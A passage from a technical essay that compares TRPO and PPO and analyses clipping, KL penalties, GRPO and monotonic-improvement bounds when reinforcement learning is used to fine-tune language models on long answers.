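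Slow computation is a less convincing reason for replacing TRPO. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues wrote that the whole update was "only slightly more expensive" than computing the gradient. We can check this by counting passes over the data, with one gradient over the full batch as one unit. TRPO uses one unit for the gradient and about one more for conjugate gradient, provided that step uses a tenth of the data. The line search adds a few passes that take less computation. PPO, with the ten epochs of the 2017 robot experiments, uses ten units. TRPO therefore needs less arithmetic for the same batch.

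PPO takes many more steps than TRPO on the same amount of data. A run of a million timesteps, in batches of 2,048, allows 488 TRPO updates or about 156,000 PPO gradient steps. TRPO can't easily do the same. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (Tomar, Shani and colleagues, 2020) reports that taking several gradient steps per batch with TRPO didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse.

TRPO also needs large batches to keep its computation low, because it saves work by estimating the Fisher matrix from only a tenth of the data. In 2015, that tenth was 100,000 states for the hopper or the walker. With a batch of 2,048 timesteps, it is about 205. The walker's policy controls six motors, so 205 states can reveal the effect of about 1,200 independent parameter changes, while a typical small policy for this task has about 5,700 parameters. All other changes incorrectly appear to have no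 effect on the policy, and the equation that TRPO solves may then have no solution. Programs work around this by adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, which is one more setting to choose. Using the whole batch would give a better matrix, but conjugate gradient would then take ten times as much computation.

This was a disadvantage where experience was scarce, but it can't explain the choice of PPO for Dota 2, where every batch was larger than any in the TRPO paper.

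Memory was not a serious obstacle either, because TRPO never stores the Fisher matrix. Conjugate gradient keeps about four vectors the length of the parameter vector, while Adam keeps two. For the Dota network, at four bytes per number, the difference is about 1.3 gigabytes. The network's activations for a large batch take up more memory, but a program can process the batch in pieces.

TRPO is harder than PPO to spread over many machines, though OpenAI released parallel versions of both algorithms in July 2017. In PPO, each machine computes a gradient and the system averages them. Heess and colleagues could update the policy without waiting for the slowest machines. TRPO uses the conjugate gradient method, in which each direction depends on the previous one, so every machine must finish one matrix-vector product before any can start the next. The method also assumes that the matrix stays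 the same throughout, so a system can't simply drop a slow machine halfway.

Most of the extra work in using TRPO was therefore engineering. A PPO step has the same form as a step in supervised learning, so existing optimizers and tools for distributed training work without changes. TRPO needs its own code for Fisher products, conjugate gradient and the line search. Tomar and colleagues add that the line search fits poorly into software such as TensorFlow, which uses a fixed graph of computations. Heess and colleagues found PPO more convenient for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. The Dota network was recurrent.

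### Shared networks and dropout

TRPO is hard to use when the policy and value function share a network, because its KL limit measures only changes in the policy. Parameters that affect only the value function can change by any amount without reaching the limit, and their entries in the Fisher matrix are all zero. Parameters in the shared layers affect both outputs, but the limit accounts only for their effect on the policy. PPO avoids the problem by including the value function's error in its objective and letting the optimizer update all the parameters together.

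The argument about dropout is weaker. Dropout changes the action probabilities at random each time the network runs, so TRPO would measure a nonzero divergence even between two policies with identical parameters, and its line search might reject a good step. But the same noise would mean that PPO's probability ratios no longer start at 1. PPO would still run, because it doesn't check whether a step meets a limit. The PPO paper reports no experiment with dropout.

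### A cheaper second-order method

Researchers also tried to reduce the computation needed for TRPO's kind of step. Wu, Mansimov and colleagues (2017) introduced ACKTR in *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation*. ACKTR approximates the Fisher matrix one layer at a time. It treats a layer's inputs as uncorrelated with the gradients at its outputs, so it needs only two small matrices per layer, one for the inputs and one for the gradients. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact Fisher matrix for the weights has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 2 million in total.

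ACKTR can invert these matrices directly, so it doesn't need conjugate gradient. It also keeps a running average of them over many updates, which lets it work with small batches. Like TRPO, it shortens a step if the estimated KL divergence would exceed a limit. Each update takes 10 to 25 per cent more computation than in an ordinary gradient method. ACKTR also handles shared networks, by treating the value function's prediction as a second random output and including it in the Fisher matrix. Shared networks are therefore a problem for TRPO as published, but not for every method of this type.

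On six Atari games, ACKTR learned faster than A2C, a standard method that uses ordinary gradients. TRPO learned only two of the games within 10 million timesteps, but this was a hard test for it. Wu and colleagues had to give it a smaller network to keep the conjugate gradient computation manageable, and TRPO's own Atari experiments had used at least 50 million timesteps per game.

OpenAI released code for ACKTR in August 2017, a month after PPO. A second-order method that needed little computation was therefore available almost from the start, so the computation required for TRPO's step can't fully explain PPO's success. It probably also helped that PPO works with any network whose gradient can be computed. ACKTR's approximation depends on the type of layer, and researchers had to work out a separate version for convolutional layers.

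### The 2017 scores

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compared clipped PPO with tuned versions of TRPO, A2C, A2C with a trust region, an ordinary policy gradient with an adaptive step size, and the gradient-free cross-entropy method. PPO did best on almost all of the seven simulated robot tasks. Each run lasted a million timesteps, as many as the 2015 TRPO paper had used for a single update on the hopper task. The comparison therefore favoured algorithms that learn quickly from little experience. It doesn't show which algorithm would do better with the large batches used in the TRPO paper.

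The Atari experiments compared PPO with A2C and ACER, but not TRPO, on 49 games with three runs per game. ACER is a more complicated algorithm that stores and reuses old experience. By average score over all of training, which favors fast learning, PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C one. By score over the last 100 episodes, which measures final performance, ACER won 28, PPO 19 and A2C one, with one tie.

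### Nine details in the code

The robot results have another weakness. Engstrom and colleagues found that OpenAI's PPO program contained nine features that the paper described only in passing or not at all, and that the corresponding TRPO program lacked:

- clipping of the value network's loss, similar to PPO's clipping of the policy objective
- scaling of rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum
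- orthogonal initialization of the network's weights, with a different scale for each layer
- a learning rate that falls during training
- clipping of rewards to a fixed range
- normalization of observations to mean 0 and variance 1
- clipping of observations to a fixed range
- hyperbolic tangent units in the hidden layers
- a cap on the overall length of the gradient

None of these is specific to PPO, so the researchers could remove them from PPO and add them to TRPO. They tuned each version separately and averaged each result over at least 80 trained policies.

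| Task | PPO with details | PPO without | TRPO with details | TRPO without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,292 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 2,791 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,043 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 1,030 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with the implementation details and TRPO without them, and PPO scores higher on all three tasks. Removing the details from PPO eliminates all of its lead on the walker, about 80 per cent on the hopper, and 60 per cent on the humanoid. When both algorithms have the details, PPO scores higher on the walker, TRPO scores higher on the humanoid, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap on the hopper.

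Engstrom and colleagues conclude that implementation details often matter much more than the choice of algorithm, and that the choice has no significant effect once the details are the same. The walker and hopper results fit the first conclusion. The second is too strong, because TRPO beats PPO by 224 points on the humanoid when both have the details, and the confidence intervals are far apart. That gap is larger than the 132 points PPO gains from the details. TRPO also received a tenth feature, a KL limit that could change during training, as a counterpart to PPO's falling learning rate.

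The researchers could test only the first four details in every combination, so the separate effects of the other five remain unknown. Reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate each clearly affected results on the walker and the humanoid. Reward scaling can help TRPO mainly through the value network, because TRPO's policy step doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

### A comparison that TRPO won

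Tomar and colleagues went further and reported that TRPO consistently outperforms PPO. They were testing their own algorithm, MDPO, which takes ten gradient steps per batch on the surrogate minus a KL penalty that grows stronger during training. In their main comparison, all three algorithms used similar implementation details and the same advantage estimator. The scores are averages over five runs of 10 million timesteps, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

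| Task | MDPO | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,361 ± 518 | 1,979 ± 672 | 2,051 ± 241 |
| Walker | 4,834 ± 607 | 4,473 ± 558 | 1,490 ± 292 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,172 ± 1,156 | 3,751 ± 910 | 2,041 ± 1,319 |
| Ant | 5,211 ± 43 | 4,682 ± 278 | 59 ± 133 |
| Humanoid | 3,234 ± 566 | 4,414 ± 132 | 529 ± 47 |
| Humanoid standing up | 155,261 ± 3,898 | 149,847 ± 2,632 | 97,223 ± 4,479 |

TRPO has the higher average on five of the six tasks, but PPO is slightly ahead on the hopper, so "consistently" overstates the result. Without the implementation details, TRPO's average is higher on every task, but by only one point on the humanoid.

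The size of the gaps reflects this version of PPO as much as the algorithm itself. On the walker, it scored less than half of what Engstrom and colleagues obtained. On the humanoid, it scored less than a twelfth of what Wang and colleagues measured for PPO, though under different conditions. Tomar and colleagues took PPO's settings from the 2017 paper, which had used them for runs of a million timesteps. On the ant, a four-legged robot, PPO and TRPO had both reached about 1,000 after a million timesteps, but then PPO's score fell while TRPO's kept rising. The result is good evidence that PPO with its usual settings can deteriorate in long runs, but weak evidence that TRPO would beat a well-tuned PPO.

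MDPO uses only ordinary gradients, yet it roughly matched TRPO, doing better on the Ant task and worse on the Humanoid task. An algorithm can therefore be as easy to build as PPO without using PPO's clipped objective.

Both studies used simulated robots with continuous motor commands and batches of 2,048 timesteps. Engstrom and colleagues' policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. The Dota network was nearly 28,000 times as large as their network for the walker. The results don't show which algorithm would earn more reward with a network of that size, with discrete actions such as words, or with millions of timesteps per batch. They also leave out the time it takes to write and debug each program. They do show that PPO's objective does not reliably produce its early lead in reward.

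### PPO gave up theory

Theory is the weakest of the three explanations. Schulman and colleagues aimed to imitate TRPO's monotonic improvement with a simpler algorithm. They supported PPO with experiments but proved no improvement theorem. Clipped PPO also lacks TRPO's check on the KL divergence.

PPO's KL-penalty version resembles the theorem more closely than TRPO does, since the theorem also contains a penalty, but the largest fixed coefficient in the 2017 comparison was 10, far below the 396 that the theorem required in the earlier example. Theoretical defences of PPO, from mirror learning to the convergence proofs of 2026, came years after researchers had adopted it. Berner and colleagues described PPO as a variant of advantage actor-critic, the family that includes A2C, without appealing to a trust region.

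PPO probably replaced TRPO mainly because it was easier to implement and scale. DeepMind's researchers chose PPO when the two methods earned about the same reward, and OpenAI made PPO its default even though ACER had the best final score on more Atari games. OpenAI's announcement described ACER as far more complicated and only marginally better. Good early scores probably helped PPO spread, but much of its measured lead over TRPO came from implementation details that TRPO could also have used.

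## What does PPO limit when it fine-tunes a language model?

When PPO fine-tunes a language model, clipping discourages large departures from the old policy within one round of training. A separate KL penalty often discourages departures from the reference policy over the whole training run. The improvement theorem concerns only the change from the old policy to the new one. Many current systems have dropped the reference penalty, and researchers disagree about how much clipping contributes.

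### One round of fine-tuning from human feedback

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize articles. They had no formula for good writing, so they asked people to pick the best of four outputs, then trained a second network, the reward model, on these choices to score any output.

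*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used the same approach to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written requests. The model first learned to imitate answers written by people. The result was both the starting point for PPO and the reference policy. PPO training then repeated this round about 500 times:

1. The current policy, which serves as the old policy for the round, writes 512 answers to prompts.
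2. The reward model scores each complete answer.
3. The program subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy.
4. A value network helps to convert the resulting rewards into an advantage for each token.
5. The program splits the answers into eight minibatches and takes one clipped gradient step on each.

For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward after step 3 is

R(x, y) = score(x, y) − β ln[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

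InstructGPT used a penalty coefficient of β = 0.02. Suppose an answer scores 1.5 and is 148 times as probable under the current policy as under the reference policy. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the penalty is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 and the reward is 1.4. The program subtracts the penalty token by token and adds the score at the end of the answer. The logarithm of the probability ratio, averaged over the current policy's own answers, is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference.

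### Two limits with different starting points

The 2017 PPO paper also used β for a KL penalty, but that penalty measured the distance from the old policy.

| | Clipping | Reference penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the new policy with | The old policy | The reference policy |
| Comparison point | Moves every round | Usually stays fixed |
| Main purpose | Keep the surrogate objective usable | Keep text coherent and the reward model reliable |

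The reference penalty doesn't impose a maximum distance. It changes the goal of training, and Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that achieves the new goal exactly:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(score(x, y)/β)

With β = 0.02, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵, or 148. An answer that starts at 1 per cent and scores 0.1 above every alternative would end at 60 per cent. With a score advantage of 1, the factor is e⁵⁰, and the penalty has almost no effect on the outcome.

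The reference penalty cannot replace a limit on each update, because a policy can change a great deal while its distance from the reference stays the same, just as a point can move around a circle without getting further from the centre. Removing the penalty therefore does not weaken the improvement theorem, though it changes which return the theorem applies to.

The penalty also measures the policy's change only on its answers to the training prompts. InstructGPT's PPO training lowered scores on some public language benchmarks. In a test on the 1.3-billion-parameter version, raising β to 100 times its usual value did not fully restore the scores. OpenAI reduced the declines by mixing ordinary text prediction into the PPO updates.

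### How small updates add up

Clipping starts over in each round, with every ratio reset to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives a token a probability of 0.01 in some context. Each round raises that probability by 20 per cent, or by less if a full 20 per cent would push the other tokens' ratios below 0.8. Every ratio then stays within PPO's usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2 in every round, even as the token's probability moves further from 0.01.

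| Rounds | Probability of the token | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 0.77 | 3.0 |

After 25 rounds, a token that the reference policy chooses 1% of the time is the most likely choice. The divergence has grown far more than 25-fold because, for small changes, it rises with the square of the distance.

In their story experiments, Ziegler and colleagues deliberately allowed a large total drift by adjusting β during training to reach a KL divergence of 6 or 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten nats over a 24-token continuation is about 0.42 nats per token, roughly 40 times the average divergence that TRPO allowed in a single update.

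Some systems also update the reference policy during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a language model to reason by rewarding correct final answers. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 gradient steps, or 25 rounds, because it expected the policy to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps and wanted to leave room for exploration. After each replacement, the penalty measures only drift from the new reference policy.

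### GRPO with one group of answers

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that removes PPO's value network. That network is usually about as large as the policy, and it has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this is especially hard when the model may later revise what it has written.

GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt from the old policy and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

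Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics question four times and only the first answer is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Each of the others | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in the first answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in the others gets −0.58. PPO applies its clipped objective to each token. With ε = 0.2, if a token in the first answer had a probability of 0.30, the gradient pushes that probability up until it reaches 0.36. If a token in a wrong answer started at the same probability, the gradient pushes it down until it reaches 0.24.

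If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out such groups.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) states that GRPO differs from PPO only in how it constructs the advantage. There is a second difference in practice, because GRPO puts the reference penalty directly into the training objective instead of the reward. For each sampled token, it calculates

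q − ln q − 1, where q = π_ref / π

The average of this quantity over the policy's own tokens is the correct KL divergence, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that using the quantity this way gives a biased gradient. At the start of a round, this gradient is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy.

The bias in GRPO's KL estimate weakens the penalty on tokens that have become much more likely than they were under the reference model. For the token that rose from 0.01 to 0.77, the correct gradient has a weight of ln 77, or about 4.3, while GRPO's has a weight of 0.99. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the bias by multiplying the estimate by the probability ratio.

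### Advantages without a value function

The improvement theorem assumes the exact advantage of every action in every state, but GRPO gives all the tokens in an answer the same advantage estimate. If a model starts an answer well, makes a mistake and then corrects it, the tokens that make the mistake get the same estimate as the tokens that correct it.

| Part of the answer | Chance of success before and after | True advantage | GRPO's estimate before scaling |
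|---|---|---|---|
| Good start | 0.25 → 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Mistake | 0.50 → 0.10 | −0.40 | +0.75 |
| Correction | 0.10 → 1.00 | +0.90 | +0.75 |

The true advantages add up to 0.75, which is the reward minus the initial chance of success. GRPO assigns this total to every part of the answer, including the mistake. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of language-model training methods, notes that using a single advantage per answer makes it extremely difficult to assign credit to specific tokens.

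Averaging over many answers removes some of the error. Nine out of ten answers with this mistake fail, so the average estimate for the mistake is 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15. The difference between this and −0.40 is the same for every token the model could have chosen at that point, so it doesn't bias the gradient at the old policy. Dropping the value function therefore mainly adds noise. But a long answer's exact wording rarely appears twice in a batch, and clipping depends on the sign of each estimate. In this answer the estimate is positive, so the clipped objective would reward making the mistake up to 20 per cent more likely.

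Dividing by the standard deviation has a different effect, which more data cannot remove. It gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With large groups, the weight on a change in accuracy is about 2 for a question with 50 per cent accuracy and 3.3 for one with 10 per cent. An update that lowers accuracy on the first by 5 points and raises it on the second by 4 would count as an improvement under this objective, although average accuracy falls. Even a perfect optimizer could therefore reduce the expected return. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the report on a model for science and mathematics problems, describes a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

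The original GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a token in a wrong 10,000-token answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong 1,000-token answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on another language model, describes equal weight for every token as standard in recent open systems.

A learned value function is not necessarily better in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, in which PPO with λ = 0.95, the usual setting for advantage estimation, did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ = 1, which makes the advantages depend less on the value network, PPO nearly matched GRPO.

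### The case for plain policy gradients

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that fine-tuning a language model does not need most of PPO's components. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so they expect destructive updates to be rare. In their experiments, clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss in an average batch. Removing clipping did no harm and, if anything, helped slightly.

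Wang and colleagues measured a figure of over 30 per cent on robot tasks, but it is not directly comparable because it includes ratios that had moved the wrong way, which PPO does not clip. Robot training also commonly takes hundreds of gradient steps per batch, while InstructGPT took eight.

Ahmadian and colleagues then compared PPO with simpler methods on models of about 7 billion parameters. Each score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer for the same prompt.

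| Method | Summaries, Pythia model | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient, token by token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, whole answer as one action | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, much as GRPO does, but without clipping or dividing by the standard deviation.

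If the whole answer is treated as one action, the only state is the prompt. The policy has no influence on which prompts it receives, so the shift in visited states that the theorem penalizes disappears. A plain gradient step can still be too long, as in the robot example in the first section.

The table is weaker evidence against clipping than the direct test because the plain policy gradient differed from PPO in its advantage estimate as well as in clipping. On the dialogue task, the Llama model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens after PPO and 39 after the plain policy gradient, which suggests that this PPO baseline worked poorly. The experiments also limited the context to 512 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained only by reinforcement learning, could write up to 65,536 tokens.

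### Long reasoning runs

Clipping is considered more important in work on reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the clip width ε crucial because too small a value removes the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while too large a value can destabilize training. Yet the first reinforcement learning stage for R1 used ε = 10, which sets the clipping limits for the probability ratio at −9 and 11. The ratio cannot be negative, so the lower limit never applies. Clipping therefore doesn't limit how much probability a wrong answer can lose in one round, and it affects a correct answer only after its probability has risen elevenfold.

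*DeepSeek-V3.2* adds a limit on the side that this setting leaves open. It leaves a whole answer out of the update if the answer has a negative advantage and the current policy has diverged too far from the old one on it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this stabilized some otherwise unstable training runs.

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, kept the clipped form but changed the rule for when to clip. Compared with the standard rule, their best version raised the average score by 50 per cent on mathematics and 14 per cent on coding. Differences this large show that the clipping rule affects training, but they don't show how often clipping occurs, and a small share of tokens might account for most of the effect.

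Clipping may also be insufficient by itself. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports training models from scratch with GRPO, reusing each batch several times and adding a KL penalty relative to the policy that had generated the batch. Without this penalty, the error rate rose during training in tasks with a reward only at the end, even though clipping remained. These models lacked the strong starting point on which Ahmadian and colleagues base their argument, so the two findings are compatible.

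According to Qi and colleagues, limits still matter in practice for pretrained models because systems take several gradient steps on the same answers to save time. The 5 per cent figure is therefore best read as a measurement under particular training settings, not a general property of language models.

### What laboratories report using

The number of gradient steps per batch has stayed small compared with robot training, while the batches have grown.

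| Training run | Answers per batch | Gradient steps per batch | Reference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 story continuation, 2019 | 1,024 | 4 | β adjusted to reach 6 or 10 nats |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 512 | 8 | β = 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | 8,192 | 16 | β = 0.001, with a moving reference |

The GPT-2 run trained on every answer four times. The other two used each answer once, but the later minibatches contained answers generated by the policy as it was several gradient steps earlier. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also describes splitting a large batch of answers into minibatches for several gradient steps.

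Recent recipes mostly start from GRPO but disagree about the reference penalty. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* omits it and says that large open systems have converged on doing so, though DeepSeek-V3.2's developers kept the penalty and corrected its estimator. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits it to encourage exploration, while *Aryabhata 2* omits it to save memory, because the policy and the reference model did not both fit on the two available GPUs. Without the penalty, clipping still discourages large changes within a round, but nothing in the objective penalizes the total drift across rounds.

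Some systems no longer alternate between generating text and updating the policy. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model for coding and other multi-step tasks, describes doing both at once on separate machines, so an answer may come from a policy that is already several updates old. The training method therefore takes the ratio of each token's current probability to the one recorded when the model generated it, and clips that ratio on both sides. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that GRPO can make such delays worse, because no answer in a group can contribute to an update until the slowest one is finished.

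## Does the guarantee hold for long generated texts?

A version of the improvement theorem holds for answers of any length, but the per-token change it covers shrinks as answers get longer. For answers of several thousand tokens, it covers only updates thousands of times smaller than the limits that language-model training uses.

### Why discounting does not suit text

Training on text normally uses a discount factor of γ = 1, because the reward depends on the finished answer, and this makes the penalty in TRPO's theorem infinite. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, call this a vanishing theorem. In their version, the trust region that guarantees improvement has a radius of (1 − γ)/(8γ), which is 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 1, where the region contains only the old policy. Cai and colleagues still cite TRPO's theorem as a formal guarantee of monotonic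 improvement.

Adding a discount is a poor remedy. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a 1,000-token answer would be worth 0.00004 at its start, so the objective would strongly favour short answers. With γ = 0.9999, a reward at the end of a 4,096-token answer would keep two thirds of its value, but the penalty would be about 400 million times A_max α². Li, Tsu and colleagues also reject raising γ gradually towards 1 during training, because the rewards are typically sparse and all-or-nothing.

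Some work on agents still uses the discounted bound. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that shop on a simulated website or carry out household tasks. Each complete text command counts as one action, so there are fewer steps than if each token were an action. But α then measures the distance between distributions over whole commands, which can grow with the number of tokens in a command.

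### An exact formula for finite answers

Qi and colleagues replaced the discounted theorem with one for answers of at most T tokens. Let rₜ be the probability ratio of token t, and R(y) the reward for answer y. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the new policy is r₁r₂⋯r_T times as likely as the old one to write it. Therefore

J(π_new) − J(π_old) = E_old[ R(y) (r₁r₂⋯r_T − 1) ]

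The product can be split into one term per token:

r₁r₂⋯r_T − 1 = Σₜ (rₜ − 1) · rₜ₊₁⋯r_T

For two tokens, this reads r₁r₂ − 1 = (r₁ − 1)r₂ + (r₂ − 1). The surrogate objective ignores how the update changes the rest of the answer, which amounts to replacing the product of later ratios with 1. This gives

- surrogate gain = E_old[ R(y) Σₜ (rₜ − 1) ]
- error = E_old[ R(y) Σₜ (rₜ − 1)(1 − rₜ₊₁⋯r_T) ]

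and the true change in return is exactly the surrogate gain minus the error.

Suppose an answer has two tokens, each correct with probability 0.5, and earns 1 if both are correct and 0 otherwise. An update raises both probabilities to 0.6, so the expected return rises from 0.25 to 0.36. Both token ratios for the correct answer are 1.2, so the surrogate gain is 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.10, and the error is 0.25 × 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.01. Subtracting the error from the surrogate gain gives the true gain of 0.11.

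### A penalty that grows with the square of the length

To bound the error, let R_max be the largest absolute reward and α again the largest total variation distance in any state. Each term of the error contains two factors besides the reward. The average of |rₜ − 1| is twice the total variation distance at that token, so it is at most 2α. The average of |1 − rₜ₊₁⋯r_T| is twice the distance between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the answer. By the coupling argument from TRPO's proof, the policies disagree with probability at most α at each of the T − t remaining tokens, so this second factor is at most 2(T − t)α. Adding up the products gives

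J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ surrogate gain − 2R_max T(T − 1)α²

For the two-token answer, the penalty is 0.04, four times the actual error. For long answers, the penalty becomes very large. The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so R_max = 1.

| Tokens | Penalty | Largest α for an error of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19,800 α² | 0.0007 |
| 4,096 | 33.5 million α² | 0.000017 |
| 16,384 | 537 million α² | 0.0000043 |

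In every row, T times α is about 0.07. The theorem therefore guarantees an error within 0.01 only if the update changes no more than about 7 per cent of the policy's answers, whatever their length. The longer the answers, the less the update can change the policy at each token.

A limit on KL divergence leads to the same problem. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume a divergence of at most 0.0001 at every token, a hundredth of TRPO's usual limit. By Pinsker's inequality, α² is then at most 0.00005. The error bound for 4,096 tokens is therefore 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001, or about 1,677, even though the return cannot change by more than 1.

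Training methods allow far larger policy changes. Qi and colleagues train on answers of up to 16,384 tokens and stop pushing a token's probability further from its old value once the estimated distance between the old and new policies at that position passes 0.15 or 0.2. If the distance were 0.2 in every state, the penalty for a 16,384-token answer would be 21 million. Even if PPO's clipping kept every possible token's ratio within 0.2 of 1, α could still reach 0.1, which would give a penalty of 335,000 for a 4,096-token answer.

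### The average-divergence bound cannot certify an improvement

Qi and colleagues also prove a bound without the factor T². Instead of adding up the possible disagreements in the rest of the answer, they use the fact that no total variation distance exceeds 1. Let D be the sum of the distances at each token, averaged over the old policy's answers. Then

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ surrogate gain − 4R_max D

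They describe this bound as tighter for long answers and closer to what per-token limits control. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) base a training method on it in *Stale but Stable*. They note that D is summed over the answer, not averaged per token, and that improvement is guaranteed only if the surrogate gain exceeds the penalty.

That condition can never hold. The surrogate gain is largest when every reward has the most favourable sign, so

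surrogate gain ≤ R_max Σₜ E_old[ |rₜ − 1| ] = 2R_max D

The penalty, 4R_max D, is at least twice the largest possible gain, so the right-hand side of the bound is at most −2R_max D. In the two-token example, D is 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70, so the bound guarantees only that the return falls by no more than 0.70.

The average-divergence bound limits losses, but never more tightly than a simpler argument does. Qi and colleagues prove as a lemma that the distance between the two policies' distributions over whole answers is at most D. Since rewards range from −R_max to R_max, the return can change by at most 2R_max D.

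The linear bound also does not help where the quadratic bound fails. If every token has the same distance α, the linear penalty is smaller than the quadratic penalty only when (T − 1)α exceeds 2, but the quadratic penalty already exceeds every possible surrogate gain once (T − 1)α passes 1.

### Tighter bounds

Li, Liu and colleagues looked for bounds that grow more slowly with length but can still certify an improvement. They write the error as a sum over tokens and bound each token's share by

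4α × (how far apart the policies' distributions over the text so far have moved)

The second factor can be limited in several ways. Adding up the distances at earlier tokens gives (t − 1)α, and the familiar T². KL divergences also add up along the text, to at most (t − 1)δ if δ is the per-token limit. But Pinsker's inequality then takes a square root, so the distance grows only as √t and the total error as T^(3/2). The third way uses the distance between whole answers, TV_ans, which is at least as large as the distance between any of their beginnings. This gives what the paper calls the mixed bound:

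|error| ≤ 4Tα · TV_ans

An adaptive bound replaces the worst-case α in the first factor with the average distance at each position. It helps when only a few positions change much.

The paper compares the bounds for an answer of 4,096 tokens, with a largest per-token KL divergence of 0.0001 and a total KL divergence of 0.01. The last column also assumes that α is 0.005 and TV_ans is 0.05, slightly below the upper bounds that Pinsker's inequality alone gives.

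| Bound | Growth with length | From KL alone | With the smaller distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Classical, with distances capped at 1 | T for long answers | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Square-root | T^(3/2) | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

Much of the last improvement comes from the assumptions, because a total divergence of 0.01 means the average token's divergence is 41 times smaller than the largest.

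Li, Liu and colleagues say that their method enables the first "non-vacuous" monotonic improvement guarantees for long-horizon training of language models. They call the classical value of 1,677 vacuous because the reward cannot exceed 1, but their best value, 4.1, is also greater than 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the assumption that TV_ans is 0.05 alone limits the change in return to 0.05, so the error bound of 4.1 is 82 times the largest possible change.

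The surrogate gain would have to exceed 4.1 to certify an improvement in this example, but it is far smaller when all the ratios are close to 1. Because the advantages at different tokens are uncorrelated under the old policy, their squares add up on average to the variance of the reward, which is at most 0.25. The squared deviations (rₜ − 1)² add up to about twice the total KL divergence, or 0.02. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the surrogate gain is then at most about √(0.02 × 0.25) = 0.07.

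The mixed bound can guarantee improvement for some pairs of policies. If the surrogate gain is no larger than TV_ans, as it should be when the surrogate is accurate, the gain can exceed the penalty only when α is below 1/(4T), which is about 0.00006 for 4,096 tokens. The new bounds greatly reduce the reported error, but the largest update for which they can guarantee improvement still shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the text.

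### Masking whole answers

Li, Liu and colleagues combine the bounds with a training rule called Trust Region Masking:

1. While generating an answer, save the old policy's probabilities for every possible next token.
2. Before a gradient step, calculate the KL divergence between the old and current policies at each token of the answer.
3. If the largest divergence exceeds δ, leave the whole answer out.
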